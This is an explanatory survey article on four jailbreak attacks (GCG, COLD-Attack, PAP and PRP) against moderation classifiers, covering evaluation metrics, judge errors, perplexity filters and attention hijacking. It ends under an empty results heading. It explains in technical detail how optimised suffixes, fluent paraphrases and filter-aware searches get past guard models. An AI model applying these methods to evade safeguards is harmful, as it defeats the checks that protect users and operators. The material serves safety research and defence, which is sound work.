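# Four jailbreak attacks against moderation classifiers: GCG, COLD-Attack, PAP and PRP

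## What a moderation classifier does and how evasion is measured

A moderation classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chat models use one to check what users type, what the chat model answers, or both, and block whatever it labels unsafe. Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and the classifier is a backup for when that training fails. A jailbreak is a prompt that a person or program writes to make that training fail. The target model is the chat model that the attacker wants a harmful answer from. When the moderation classifier is itself a language model, researchers call it a guard model.

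GCG, COLD-Attack, PAP and PRP are jailbreak attacks published in 2023 and 2024. The reported rates at which each gets past a classifier vary widely, partly because the attacks and classifiers differ and partly because experimenters counted different things.

### The path of a request

In a service with classifiers for both input and output, the input filter checks the user's prompt first. If it labels the prompt unsafe, the service returns a stock refusal and the target model never runs. Otherwise the prompt goes to the target model, which may still refuse. The output filter then checks the target model's response, which reaches the user only if the filter labels it safe. Many services use only one of the two filters. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these safeguards, adds a third position inside the target model, where a detector examines the model's internal features while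 it generates.

An input filter saves the compute needed to generate an answer that nobody will receive. An output filter can help when a disguised request looks harmless, because a useful harmful answer usually has to contain the harmful material in some readable form. The output filter also usually receives the whole exchange, including the prompt, and labels the last turn.

Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the filter allows the text it inspects and the target model's answer is harmful. When filters check both the prompt and the answer, both filters must allow the text and the answer must be harmful.

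### From a score to a decision

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on part of a set of 13,997 prompts and answers that Meta's red team had labelled by hand. The classifier's input is a list of harm categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chat model's. The six original categories were violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. An operator can swap in a different list without retraining the model. The first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", the next line names the categories that the text violates.

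The score comes from that first word. A language model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion, which keeps only the logits of the two label words and rescales them so that they sum to one. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

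p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The probability depends only on the gap between u and s. If u is larger by 1, the probability is about 0.73. The operator sets a threshold, and the filter blocks any text that scores above it, so text that scores 0.73 is blocked at a threshold of 0.5 but passes at 0.8. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. To evade a guard model, an attack therefore has to push u minus s below a fixed value.

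Inan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Moderation API as a GPT-based classifier that scores text in each of eleven categories, such as hate and harassment. To get a single verdict from tools like this, they took the highest category score, so text is classified as unsafe if any one category is over the threshold.

These scores are poor estimates of how likely a label is to be correct. When a well-calibrated classifier gives a label 90% confidence, the label is right nine times in ten. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on twelve datasets by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gap, in each group, between the confidence and the share of correct labels. The smallest average gap was 14.4 percentage points for prompts and 11.4 for answers. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard (an open guard model from 2024) made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.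 Jailbreaks widened the gap, more so for prompts than for answers, perhaps because jailbreak prompts resemble the training data less than the answers do. A guard model can have poorly calibrated scores and still be good at telling harmful text from harmless. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% (F1 combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of alarms that were right) but a confidence gap of 34.9 points.

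### Harmful content and jailbreak form

Llama Guard, OpenAI Moderation and WildGuard classify text by whether it asks for, or contains, something that a policy forbids. *WildGuard* (2024) trains its classifier on plain and adversarial harmful requests, and also has it label harmful answers and refusals.

Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, detects signs of a jailbreak, regardless of what the prompt requests. A content classifier should flag a plainly worded question about how to commit a crime, but the question contains no jailbreak for Prompt Guard to detect. If a harmless question is wrapped in a well-known jailbreak text, Prompt Guard should flag it and a content classifier should not.

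Experiments support this distinction. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), published the next year as *JailbreakRadar* (2025), tested 17 attacks on eight chat models that have since been replaced. Prompt Guard stopped nearly every attack that started from a known, human-written jailbreak but was much less effective against several others. OpenAI Moderation let most attacks through, which Chu and colleagues attributed to its looking for forbidden content rather than jailbreaks. Bypass rates against Prompt Guard and Llama Guard therefore measure different things, even when the attack is the same.

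### What the four attacks set out to defeat

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the target model's gradients to choose tokens that make a compliant answer more likely when added to the end of a harmful request. COLD-Attack also uses gradients, but it samples whole stretches of text under added constraints, such as fluency. PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) uses a language model to rewrite the request as an appeal based on ordinary human persuasion. PRP attacks a guard model that checks the target model's answers. It searches for a short text that changes the guard model's label to "safe" and gets the target model to include that text in its answer.

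GCG, COLD-Attack and PAP were designed to overcome the target model's refusal, not to evade a moderation classifier, so a GCG prompt that gets past Llama Guard does so as a by-product. PRP is an adaptive attack, meaning it was designed for the particular defence it faces. The attacker's access also matters. GCG and COLD-Attack need white-box access to a model's weights and gradients, but the attacker can compute a prompt on an open model and then try it on a closed one, which researchers call transfer. PAP needs only black-box access, where the attacker sends text and reads the output.

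### The rates

Four rates recur in this literature.

Bypass rate = attack attempts that the classifier labels safe / all attack attempts

Detection rate = attack attempts that the classifier labels unsafe / all attack attempts = 1 − bypass rate

Attack success rate = attempts that end with a harmful answer reaching the user / all attack attempts

False positive rate = harmless texts that the classifier blocks / all harmless texts

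Chu and colleagues use the bypass rate in this form, and Wang and colleagues call it the pass guardrail rate. The detection rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a useless classifier that blocks every text has a detection rate of 100%.

Bypass and success rates can differ widely. In an invented example, an attacker makes 100 attempts against a target model behind an input filter. The filter passes 40 of them, and 50 of the 100 would draw a harmful answer if the filter were off. Only 10 attempts both pass the filter and draw a harmful answer.

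| | Would draw a harmful answer | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter passes | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Filter blocks | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The bypass rate is 40%, the detection rate is 60% and the attack success rate is 10%. A paper that tested the target model alone would report an attack success rate of 50% for the same attack.

Multiplying 40% by 50% to get 20% would be correct only if passing the filter and drawing a harmful answer were independent. In the table, a quarter of the prompts that pass the filter would work on the target model, compared with two thirds of those it blocks. One possible reason is that the target model, like the filter, has to recognise the request, so a prompt that buries it deeply enough to pass the filter may draw an answer about something else. With totals of 40 and 50, the number of attempts that do both could be anything from 0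 to 40. Measuring the attack success rate therefore requires running the filter and the target model together, because it can't be calculated from a bypass rate and a test of the bare target model.

The bypass rate can overstate how often an attack defeats an output filter. When the target model refuses a request, the filter is right to label the refusal safe, but the definition above still counts the attempt as a bypass. If the model refuses every request and the filter labels every refusal safe, the bypass rate is 100% even though the attack success rate is zero. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting, for output filters, only failures to detect harmful content in the answer. Readers need to check which count a paper uses.

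An attack's measured success rate also depends on how many tries it gets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, criticize the literature for mixing single-try and multiple-try results. For most attacks, Chu and colleagues generated one answer per prompt, but for an attack that varies the target model's sampling settings, they generated 50 per question and counted a success if any was harmful. An attack with a 10% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, so single-try and multiple-try rates should not be compared directly.

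### Who decides that an answer counts

Bypass rates can be computed from the classifier's labels alone, but attack success rates require a judge (a person, a model or a rule) to decide whether each answer is harmful. Human judgment is the standard, but it is too expensive for thousands of answers.

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". An answer that contains none of them counts as a success. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original GCG paper used this rule to decide whether the target model had refused. The rule overcounts successes because an answer can fail to help without apologizing. It may repeat the question, drift to another subject, break down into nonsense or offer generalities.

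Huang and colleagues also collected GPT-4o-mini's answers to jailbreak prompts, discarded those with refusal phrases, and labelled the remaining 330 by hand. A judge that checks for refusal phrases would count practically all 330 as successes. Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports that the human labels counted only 73, or 22%. The labelling standard was strict, requiring a complete, clear answer to the original question. A looser standard would have counted more successes, but hardly enough to close the gap.

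*JailbreakRadar* (Chu et al.) compared three automatic judges with human labels on 640 randomly chosen answers. Three annotators labelled each answer, and the majority vote determined the final label.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Wrong out of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | 75.63% | 156 |
| Judging model with a single label | 67.03% | 211 |
| JailbreakRadar's own method | 94.84% | 33 |

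Their own method asks GPT-4 whether the answer adds anything beyond the wording of the request, whether it contains the information the attacker wanted, and whether it includes any of the requested content or at least shows a willingness to provide it. An attack counts as a success only if all three labels are positive. Surprisingly, a language model with a single label did worse than a list of phrases, likely because a random sample contains many plain refusals, which the list labels correctly.

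The JailbreakRadar judge fell far short of 94.84% in another test. Huang and colleagues ran it on their 330 answers, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4, and it agreed with the human labels 29.09% of the time. It found 98.63% of the true successes, but only 23.61% of the answers it marked as successes were real. These figures imply that it marked 305 answers as jailbreaks, of which 72 were real, giving an attack success rate of 92% when the rate from the human labels was 22%. Huang and colleagues were proposing a rival judge and had built their data to be difficult. They also required a complete answer, whereas JailbreakRadar accepts a partial one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any high success rate that rests on one automatic judge.

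Mu, who has no judge of his or her own in the comparison, tested six judges on the same 330 answers and on another 400 with human labels. The five judges that need a general-purpose model all ran on the same one. JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each, did best, with accuracies of 95.2% and 92.3% on the two sets. It wrongly counted 3.9% and 5.8% of the failed attempts as successes. Mu notes that each dataset came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, and JADES is one of those judges. The choice of underlying model matters about as much as the method. StrongREJECT, a judge that screens out refusals and then rates how specific and convincing an answer is, was 80.89% accurate on the 330 answers when Huang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o-mini, and 93.0% accurate when Mu ran it on a Qwen model.

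Some papers use a guard model as the judge, which is especially problematic in research on evading such models. One judge in Huang and colleagues' comparison screened for refusal phrases and then applied Llama Guard. It detected none of the 73 successes, yet its accuracy was 77.88%, the same as if it had labelled every answer a failure. If the same guard model, at the same threshold, serves as both output filter and judge, every answer that reaches the user has already been labelled "safe", so the measured attack success rate is zero whatever the answers contain.

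Judges can also undercount successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a panel of three automatic evaluators against human labels on 600 examples and found 89.0% agreement. The panel wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

The effect of such errors on a published success rate depends on the true rate. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time, a judge with those error rates counts about three quarters of the successes, wrongly adds 2.3% of the failures, and reports roughly 3%, three times the true rate. If the attack truly succeeds half the time, the same judge reports about 39%. The errors cancel only near a true rate of 9%. Strong filters push success rates down towards the range where false successes outnumber real ones, so a small attack success rate against a good classifier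 may consist largely of the judge's mistakes.

### The prompt sets

The rates also depend on which harmful requests the attacker starts from, and three collections supply most of them. AdvBench, released with GCG in 2023, contains 520 harmful requests. HarmBench pairs a set of harmful behaviours with a classifier, fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B, that decides whether an answer exhibits the behaviour. JailbreakBench has 100 misuse requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each request with a harmless one on the same topic to also test whether a model refuses too much.

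AdvBench is the oldest of them and the weakest. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in it, and Beyer and colleagues object that its prompts are repetitive. Detecting 24 versions of one request is weaker evidence that a detector works than detecting 24 different requests. Beyer and colleagues also object that some prompts, such as questions about drugs, concern things that are illegal only in certain places.

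Chat models would not refuse every request in these collections. In the 160-question set that Chu and colleagues compiled for their study, questions sent without any attack got answers that the study's judge labelled harmful 41% of the time on average. The rate was 3% for questions about illegal activities and 86% for questions about political activities. The same must hold for classifiers. Llama Guard's original list had no category for political campaigning, so a request about it could pass without any disguise. A study that counts this as evasion attributes to the attack a result caused by a gap in the policy. Studies can easily avoid this error by first running the unaltered requests through the classifier and reporting how many pass.

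The sets are also small. Beyer and colleagues put the usual size at 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies draw as few as 40 from a larger set. They calculate that if 75 of 150 attempts succeed, a measured rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 42% to 58%. By the same method, the invented example's 10 successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a true rate of either 5% or 17%.

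## GCG: optimised suffixes and the traces they leave

Before 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to generate them automatically rarely worked against chat models with safety training. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a search program could generate jailbreaks that worked against these models. The attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged, and the program picks the tokens that follow it, called the suffix, to make the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

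### The loss and the search

GCG targets an opening sentence that agrees to the request, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. Targeting a complete harmful answer would be harder, since a request has many possible answers and the attacker would have to pick one. The opening sentence also repeats the request, because a suffix could make the model say only "sure" by telling it to forget the request and tell a joke.

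Let x be the prompt (the request and the suffix together) and let y be the agreeing sentence, with tokens y1 to yH. The loss is the negative log probability of that sentence:

L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yH | x, y1, …, yH−1)]

If the sentence has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. At 0.9 per token, the sentence has a probability of 0.35 and the loss is 1.05. The attacker can change only the suffix, so GCG searches for a suffix with a low loss. The formula has no term for how natural the suffix reads or for a moderation classifier's score.

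The search is difficult because an attacker can change the pixels of an image slightly in the direction the gradient gives, but can only replace a token with a different token. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to estimate which replacement tokens at each position in the suffix would lower the loss most. It then runs the model on a sample of these single replacements, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and repeats. An older method, AutoPrompt, works almost the same way but chooses one position first and considers replacements only there. Considering every position made GCG much more successful. It made Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, output the exact harmful string for 57% of the target strings, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt.

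An attacker can also look for a universal suffix, which works on many requests. To find one, the program adds up the losses for several requests, and for several models if the suffix is meant to transfer.

### Results in 2023

Zou and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat and on Vicuna-7B, an open model trained on ChatGPT's answers. They tried a separate suffix for each harmful request, and also one universal suffix that they optimised on 25 requests and tested on 100 others.

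| Target model | Separate suffixes | Universal suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56% | 84% |

Oddly, the universal suffix did better on Llama 2 than suffixes made for each request. Perhaps a search over many requests is less likely to settle on a string that lowers the loss for one sentence without leading to a harmful answer.

According to Huang and colleagues, these rates come from checking answers against a list of refusal phrases, a method that tends to inflate them. However, *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper on defending against transferred suffixes, reports that a judge using WildGuard gave rates similar to phrase matching on models where both were available. The inflation may therefore be modest for GCG on weakly defended models, where most answers that don't refuse are harmful.

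The transfer results drew more attention because they involved closed models, whose weights the attacker had never seen. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chat models, and tested them on 388 harmful requests.

| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
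| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, so each request gets up to four tries. For Google's PaLM-2, the experimenters also generated eight answers per prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. PaLM-2's 66% success rate therefore reflects up to 32 tries per request.

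Zou and colleagues attributed the high rate on GPT-3.5 to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers. This training makes Vicuna something like a copy of ChatGPT, and research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer well from a copy to the original. If so, Claude 2's low rate might be due less to its safety training than to the lack of a similar copy of Claude. They also found that the transfer rate rose during the first half of the search and then fell, even though the loss on the open models didn't get worse. This suggests that the suffix was becoming too specific to those models.

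### Transfer to newer models

Newer models have since replaced all the closed models in that table, and some later models resist GCG even when the attacker has their weights. *AnchorRep* reports that GCG, run directly on the target model, succeeded on 77% of AdvBench requests with Mistral but only 5% with Llama-3-8B. It attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. Using a different judge, Wang and colleagues similarly found success rates of 13% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 89% for the older Vicuna-13B.

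Transfer to closed models has become much rarer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes made on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against seven other models. The suffixes worked in fewer than 2% of attempts on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all released in 2025. Suffixes made for a single task worked 1.9% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and universal ones 7.7%. Transfer within the Qwen family was far more common. The much larger Qwen3-235B followed the planted instructions in 24.4% of attempts with single-task suffixes and 29.6% with universal ones.

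That experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks and tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zou and colleagues, who tested harmful requests and optimised their transfer suffixes on several models at once. Still, the gap between 25% within a family and 2% outside it fits their explanation for GPT-3.5, that transfer works best between related models.

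Suffixes may not transfer even between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) found almost no transfer, in either direction, between open models and copies with a small set of added weights. Those weights were a defence against suffix attacks, so ordinary fine-tuning might not have the same effect.

### Two traces in the prompt

A GCG prompt gives an input filter two kinds of evidence. The first is the request itself, which GCG doesn't paraphrase or disguise, so a content classifier such as Llama Guard still receives its full original wording. If the classifier would block the plain request, the suffix can change the classifier's label only by accident. An output filter gets similar evidence, because the agreeing sentence restates the request and the harmful answer that follows is usually in plain language. Guard models still miss some GCG prompts, however.

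The other trace is the suffix itself. The loss doesn't measure fluency, so the search keeps any token that helps, and the result is mostly a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Zou and colleagues noticed that some suffixes contained phrases resembling instructions, especially when they had used several requests and models, but few people would mistake one for ordinary writing. An ordinary language model with no training on jailbreaks can measure how improbable such text is.

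### Perplexity filters

The usual measure is perplexity. For a text x with t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) × [log p(x1) + log p(x2 | x1) + … + log p(xt | x1, …, xt−1)])

A perplexity of 1,000 means that each token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a random pick from 1,000 equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter is a moderation classifier that blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It needs no list of forbidden topics and doesn't assess the content of the request.

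Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 GCG prompts on Vicuna-7B and measured their perplexity with OpenAI's GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. All scored above 200, excluding prompts that still contained the repetitive filler the search starts with.

Alon and Kamfonas had trouble with harmless text because some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts they collected had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These were mostly single words and short phrases, particularly ones with code, mathematics, spelling mistakes or non-English words. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Adding one extra "d" at the end raises it to 1,045, which is over the threshold of about 1,000 that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas.

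They solved much of this problem by considering the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. A GCG prompt is fairly long because it contains a complete request as well as a suffix, whereas the harmless prompts with very high perplexity were mostly short. A small classifier trained on both measures caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, excluding those that still contained the filler. Alon and Kamfonas compared it with a plain perplexity threshold using the F2 score, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, the share of attacks caught. On suffix attacks alone, the classifier scored 99.1% and the best plain threshold 91.6%. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set because they read like normal prose.

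Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that no unaltered harmful request would trigger the filter. They tested the filter with five open chat models, each computing the perplexity of its own prompts. No GCG prompts got through for four of the models, and 1% did for the fifth.

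The same filter blocked an average of 6.3% of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, with rates ranging from 2.7% with Falcon to 11% with Vicuna. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that simply rejects prompts, and suggested applying another defence to high-perplexity prompts instead.

They also tried a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into short chunks and blocks it if any chunk is too improbable. They did this because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a suffix. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 500. The windowed filter caught every GCG prompt but wrongly blocked 8.9% of the harmless instructions.

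An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that fools both the filter and the model. Zou and colleagues had expected such attacks to succeed. They pointed out that detectors of this kind had always failed in computer vision, because fooling the detector and the model together was about as easy as fooling the model alone. Jain and colleagues found it much harder with text. As they gave perplexity more weight, GCG could almost always pass the ordinary filter, but it became less effective against the target model. The windowed filter was harder to pass. Their best variant succeeded against the target models in 52% of attempts and passed the windowed filter in 32%, so at most 32% of attempts did both.

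Jain and colleagues limited this result to the search methods of 2023. Their experiment shows that GCG was bad at writing fluent text, but it leaves open whether a better search could do it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) later reported that, on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

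### Why 62% of GCG prompts passed one filter

In 2025, Wang and colleagues found that their perplexity filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts made for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. By contrast, the two studies from 2023 had suggested that such filters stop GCG.

The threshold is an obvious possible cause. Wang and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-7B and set the threshold at the highest value of any plain harmful request in JailbreakBench, so a single request with unusually high perplexity could make the filter lenient towards everything else. The filter does seem to have been lenient, as it had the lowest false positive rate of the 13 guardrails they tested on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

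But the threshold can't be the whole explanation. Jain and colleagues used the same rule with a different set of requests and let through at most 1%. When Wang and colleagues used the same filter and threshold on GCG prompts made for Vicuna-13B, only 4% passed. They had 100 harmful requests for each target model, so a difference of 58 points is too large to be chance. Llama-2-7B must have assigned higher probabilities to the suffixes for Llama 3 than to the ones for Vicuna.

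One possible reason is that the models divide text into tokens differently. Llama 3's vocabulary is about four times the size of Llama 2's, so when Llama-2-7B scores a string that GCG assembled from Llama 3's tokens, many of those tokens break into several shorter pieces. The later pieces of a word are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which would lower the average. Vicuna-13B shares Llama 2's vocabulary, so the average for its suffixes wouldn't be lowered in this way.

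Leftover filler is another possible reason, though the attack success rates are weak evidence against it. Prompts that still had the filler Alon and Kamfonas noticed scored below 18. If the search made little progress against Llama 3, more of its suffixes might have kept some filler and passed for that reason. The prompts that passed should then mainly have been failures. But GCG succeeded on 13% of requests without the filter and on 10% with it, so most of the suffixes that worked seem to have passed too. The evidence is weak because there were so few successes.

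On Vicuna, the filter cut the attack success rate from 89% to 3%. Every result in which a perplexity filter stopped nearly all GCG prompts comes from suffixes made on Vicuna or Guanaco, both descended from Meta's early Llama models, and that is a narrow basis for a general claim about GCG. A lower threshold would have caught more of the Llama 3 suffixes but also caused more false alarms. Researchers can't copy the right threshold from another paper. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity values from different language models aren't comparable, so a threshold of 1,000 for GPT-2 has no fixed equivalent for Llama-2-7B.

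Newer detectors try to find where in the prompt a suffix begins. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token in the context of its neighbours. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measure how uncertain the model is about each next token and keep a running total of how far that uncertainty exceeds its normal level. The total falls back to zero after an isolated jump, such as a typo might cause, but if the uncertainty stays high for many tokens, it keeps rising and sets off an alarm. The method targets suffixes that read naturally, which can leave the perplexity of the whole prompt similar to that of harmless text.

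### What a suffix does inside the target model

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied why nonsensical suffixes make a model comply, mainly using Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google. They combined 1,200 suffixes with 741 harmful requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. Although each suffix had been optimised for a single request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

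Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where the model's answer should begin. The model prepares its first word at these tokens, using information that attention carries forward from earlier in the prompt. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to these final tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text usually had much less effect.

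To check whether this happened only because the suffix no longer produced the agreeing first sentence, they wrote that sentence into the answer themselves and repeated the test. For most suffixes, the block still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail, so the suffix must do more than produce that sentence. They also tried the reverse, copying the attention output at the final tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one for the same request. In most cases, the failed attempt then succeeded.

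To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues used a dominance score. Let v be the total output of attention at the last fixed token in some layer of the model, and let a be the part of v that comes from the suffix. Then:

dominance of the suffix = (a · v) / (v · v)

The dot product a · v is large when a is large and points in the same direction as v. The scores of all the tokens in the prompt add up to 1, so each score is roughly a share, although individual contributions can be negative. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of suffix in the comparison, including a handwritten jailbreak that told the model to cooperate. In some layers the suffix accounted for almost the entire output, and the harmful request contributed almost nothing. The researchers call this hijacking. It suggests that the model complies because, when it starts to answer,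 very little information about the request's harmfulness reaches the place where a refusal would form.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. The correlation is moderate, so dominance clearly isn't the only thing that makes a suffix universal. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers took the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the final tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. GCG's success rate then fell sharply in all three models.

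| Target model | Normal | With the strongest contributions reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Every model starts at 60% because the researchers chose the prompts to include both failures and successes. Scores on two tests of general ability dropped by about two points at most.

Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't test a moderation classifier, so applying their findings to one is an inference. A guard model has its own weights, and its operator puts the conversation inside a different set of instructions, with different tokens just before the output. The search tuned the suffix to dominate a particular position in the target model, and there is no reason to expect it to dominate the position where a guard model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". If it doesn't, the request still influences the label. The suffix would also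 have to push the label towards "safe". GCG raises the probability of an agreeing sentence, which a guard model never has to write, and doesn't optimise the gap between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe".

The argument is weaker when the two models are related. Llama Guard started out as Llama 2 7B, the base model behind one of GCG's original targets, and the Qwen results show that suffixes can transfer within a family. Gibberish can also confuse a classifier without any hijacking, because its training data contained little text like it. An attacker with white-box access to the classifier doesn't need either effect, since a similar search can optimise a string for the label "safe".

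## COLD-Attack: optimised text that reads naturally

GCG produces gibberish because its loss rewards only an agreeing answer. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, wanted an automatic search that would produce ordinary-looking text. Research on controlled text generation had already solved most of this problem, with methods for finding text that meets several requirements at once, such as containing certain words, expressing a certain mood or fitting between two given sentences. Guo and colleagues took one of these methods, COLD (constrained decoding with Langevin dynamics), and added the requirement that the target model complies.

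### One energy for several requirements

COLD gives each requirement a score, called an energy, which is low when the text meets the requirement well. The total energy is a weighted sum:

E(y) = λ1 E1(y) + λ2 E2(y) + … + λm Em(y)

Here y is the text the program is looking for, and each weight λ sets how much one requirement counts.

The energy for attack success is GCG's loss, which is low when the target model is likely to agree. The energy for fluency is low when a language model assigns each token a high probability given the tokens before it. Another energy rewards or penalises listed words, which can make the text sound cheerful or anxious.

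The energy for keeping the original meaning compares the request with the new text using vectors, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens. The program averages the token vectors in each text and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Because an average ignores word order, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would count as identical. The measure therefore tracks whether two texts share a vocabulary and a topic, and only roughly whether they contain the same request.

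The requirements compete. Suppose one text has an attack energy of 2 and a fluency energy of 9, and another has 3 and 4. With equal weights, the second text wins because its total energy is lower, at 7 against 11. If the attack energy counts ten times as much, the first wins, at 29 against 34. Guo and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often on Llama 2 when they raised the weight on fluency. Requiring rewritten requests to contain cheerful words lowered success on Llama 2 from 74% to 58%, and requiring anxious words lowered it to 40%. Anxious words made no difference on Mistral.

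### From scores to words

GCG has to test replacement tokens one at a time because text can't change by small amounts. COLD-Attack avoids this by giving every token in the vocabulary a score at each position in the text. These scores can change by small amounts, so the program repeatedly shifts them all in the direction that lowers the energy. It also adds random noise at each step, which helps it escape mediocre solutions and produces different texts on different runs. This combination of gradient steps and noise is called Langevin dynamics. To turn the final scores into text, the program uses a language model to propose likely next tokens at each position, then picks the proposed token with the highest score. Choosing only from likely tokens keeps the text readable, but the text may have a higher energy than the scores it came from.

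### Three forms and what a filter can still see

In the continuation form, the program adds a fluent passage after the unchanged harmful request. As with GCG, an input filter still receives the request in its original wording, and cutting off the added passage would leave the plain request. But the join is hard to spot. BERT, an older language model that can predict whether one sentence plausibly follows another, classified between 88% and 98% of the continuations as plausible, depending on the target model. Some of the paper's examples break off in mid-sentence, which might help a filter detect them, although real users also send unfinished text.

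In the paraphrase form, the program rewrites the whole request, so there is no separate passage to remove. An input filter receives a new sentence that should keep most of the original content, because the energy penalises a change of topic. The rewritten requests stayed closer to the original wording than GPT-4's paraphrases did, scoring between 0.41 and 0.60 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4. A classifier that recognises the original request therefore has a good chance of recognising the rewritten one. If the meaning changes, the classifier may pass the text, but the target model may then answer a milder question.

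The third form places a passage between the request and a second instruction that controls the answer's tone, vocabulary, format or style. The whole prompt has to read smoothly. The input filter again receives the unaltered request. The harmful answer is harder for the output filter to detect than in the earlier forms, because it may be structured data or a social media post rather than plain prose. A filter trained on few such answers might miss more of them.

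There is little evidence on this last point, or on how well any filter handles the paraphrase form. Guo and colleagues used only continuations when they tested COLD-Attack against defences, and Chu and colleagues also ran only that form. So the two forms that Guo and colleagues designed to be harder to spot have been tested least against classifiers.

### Results in the original paper

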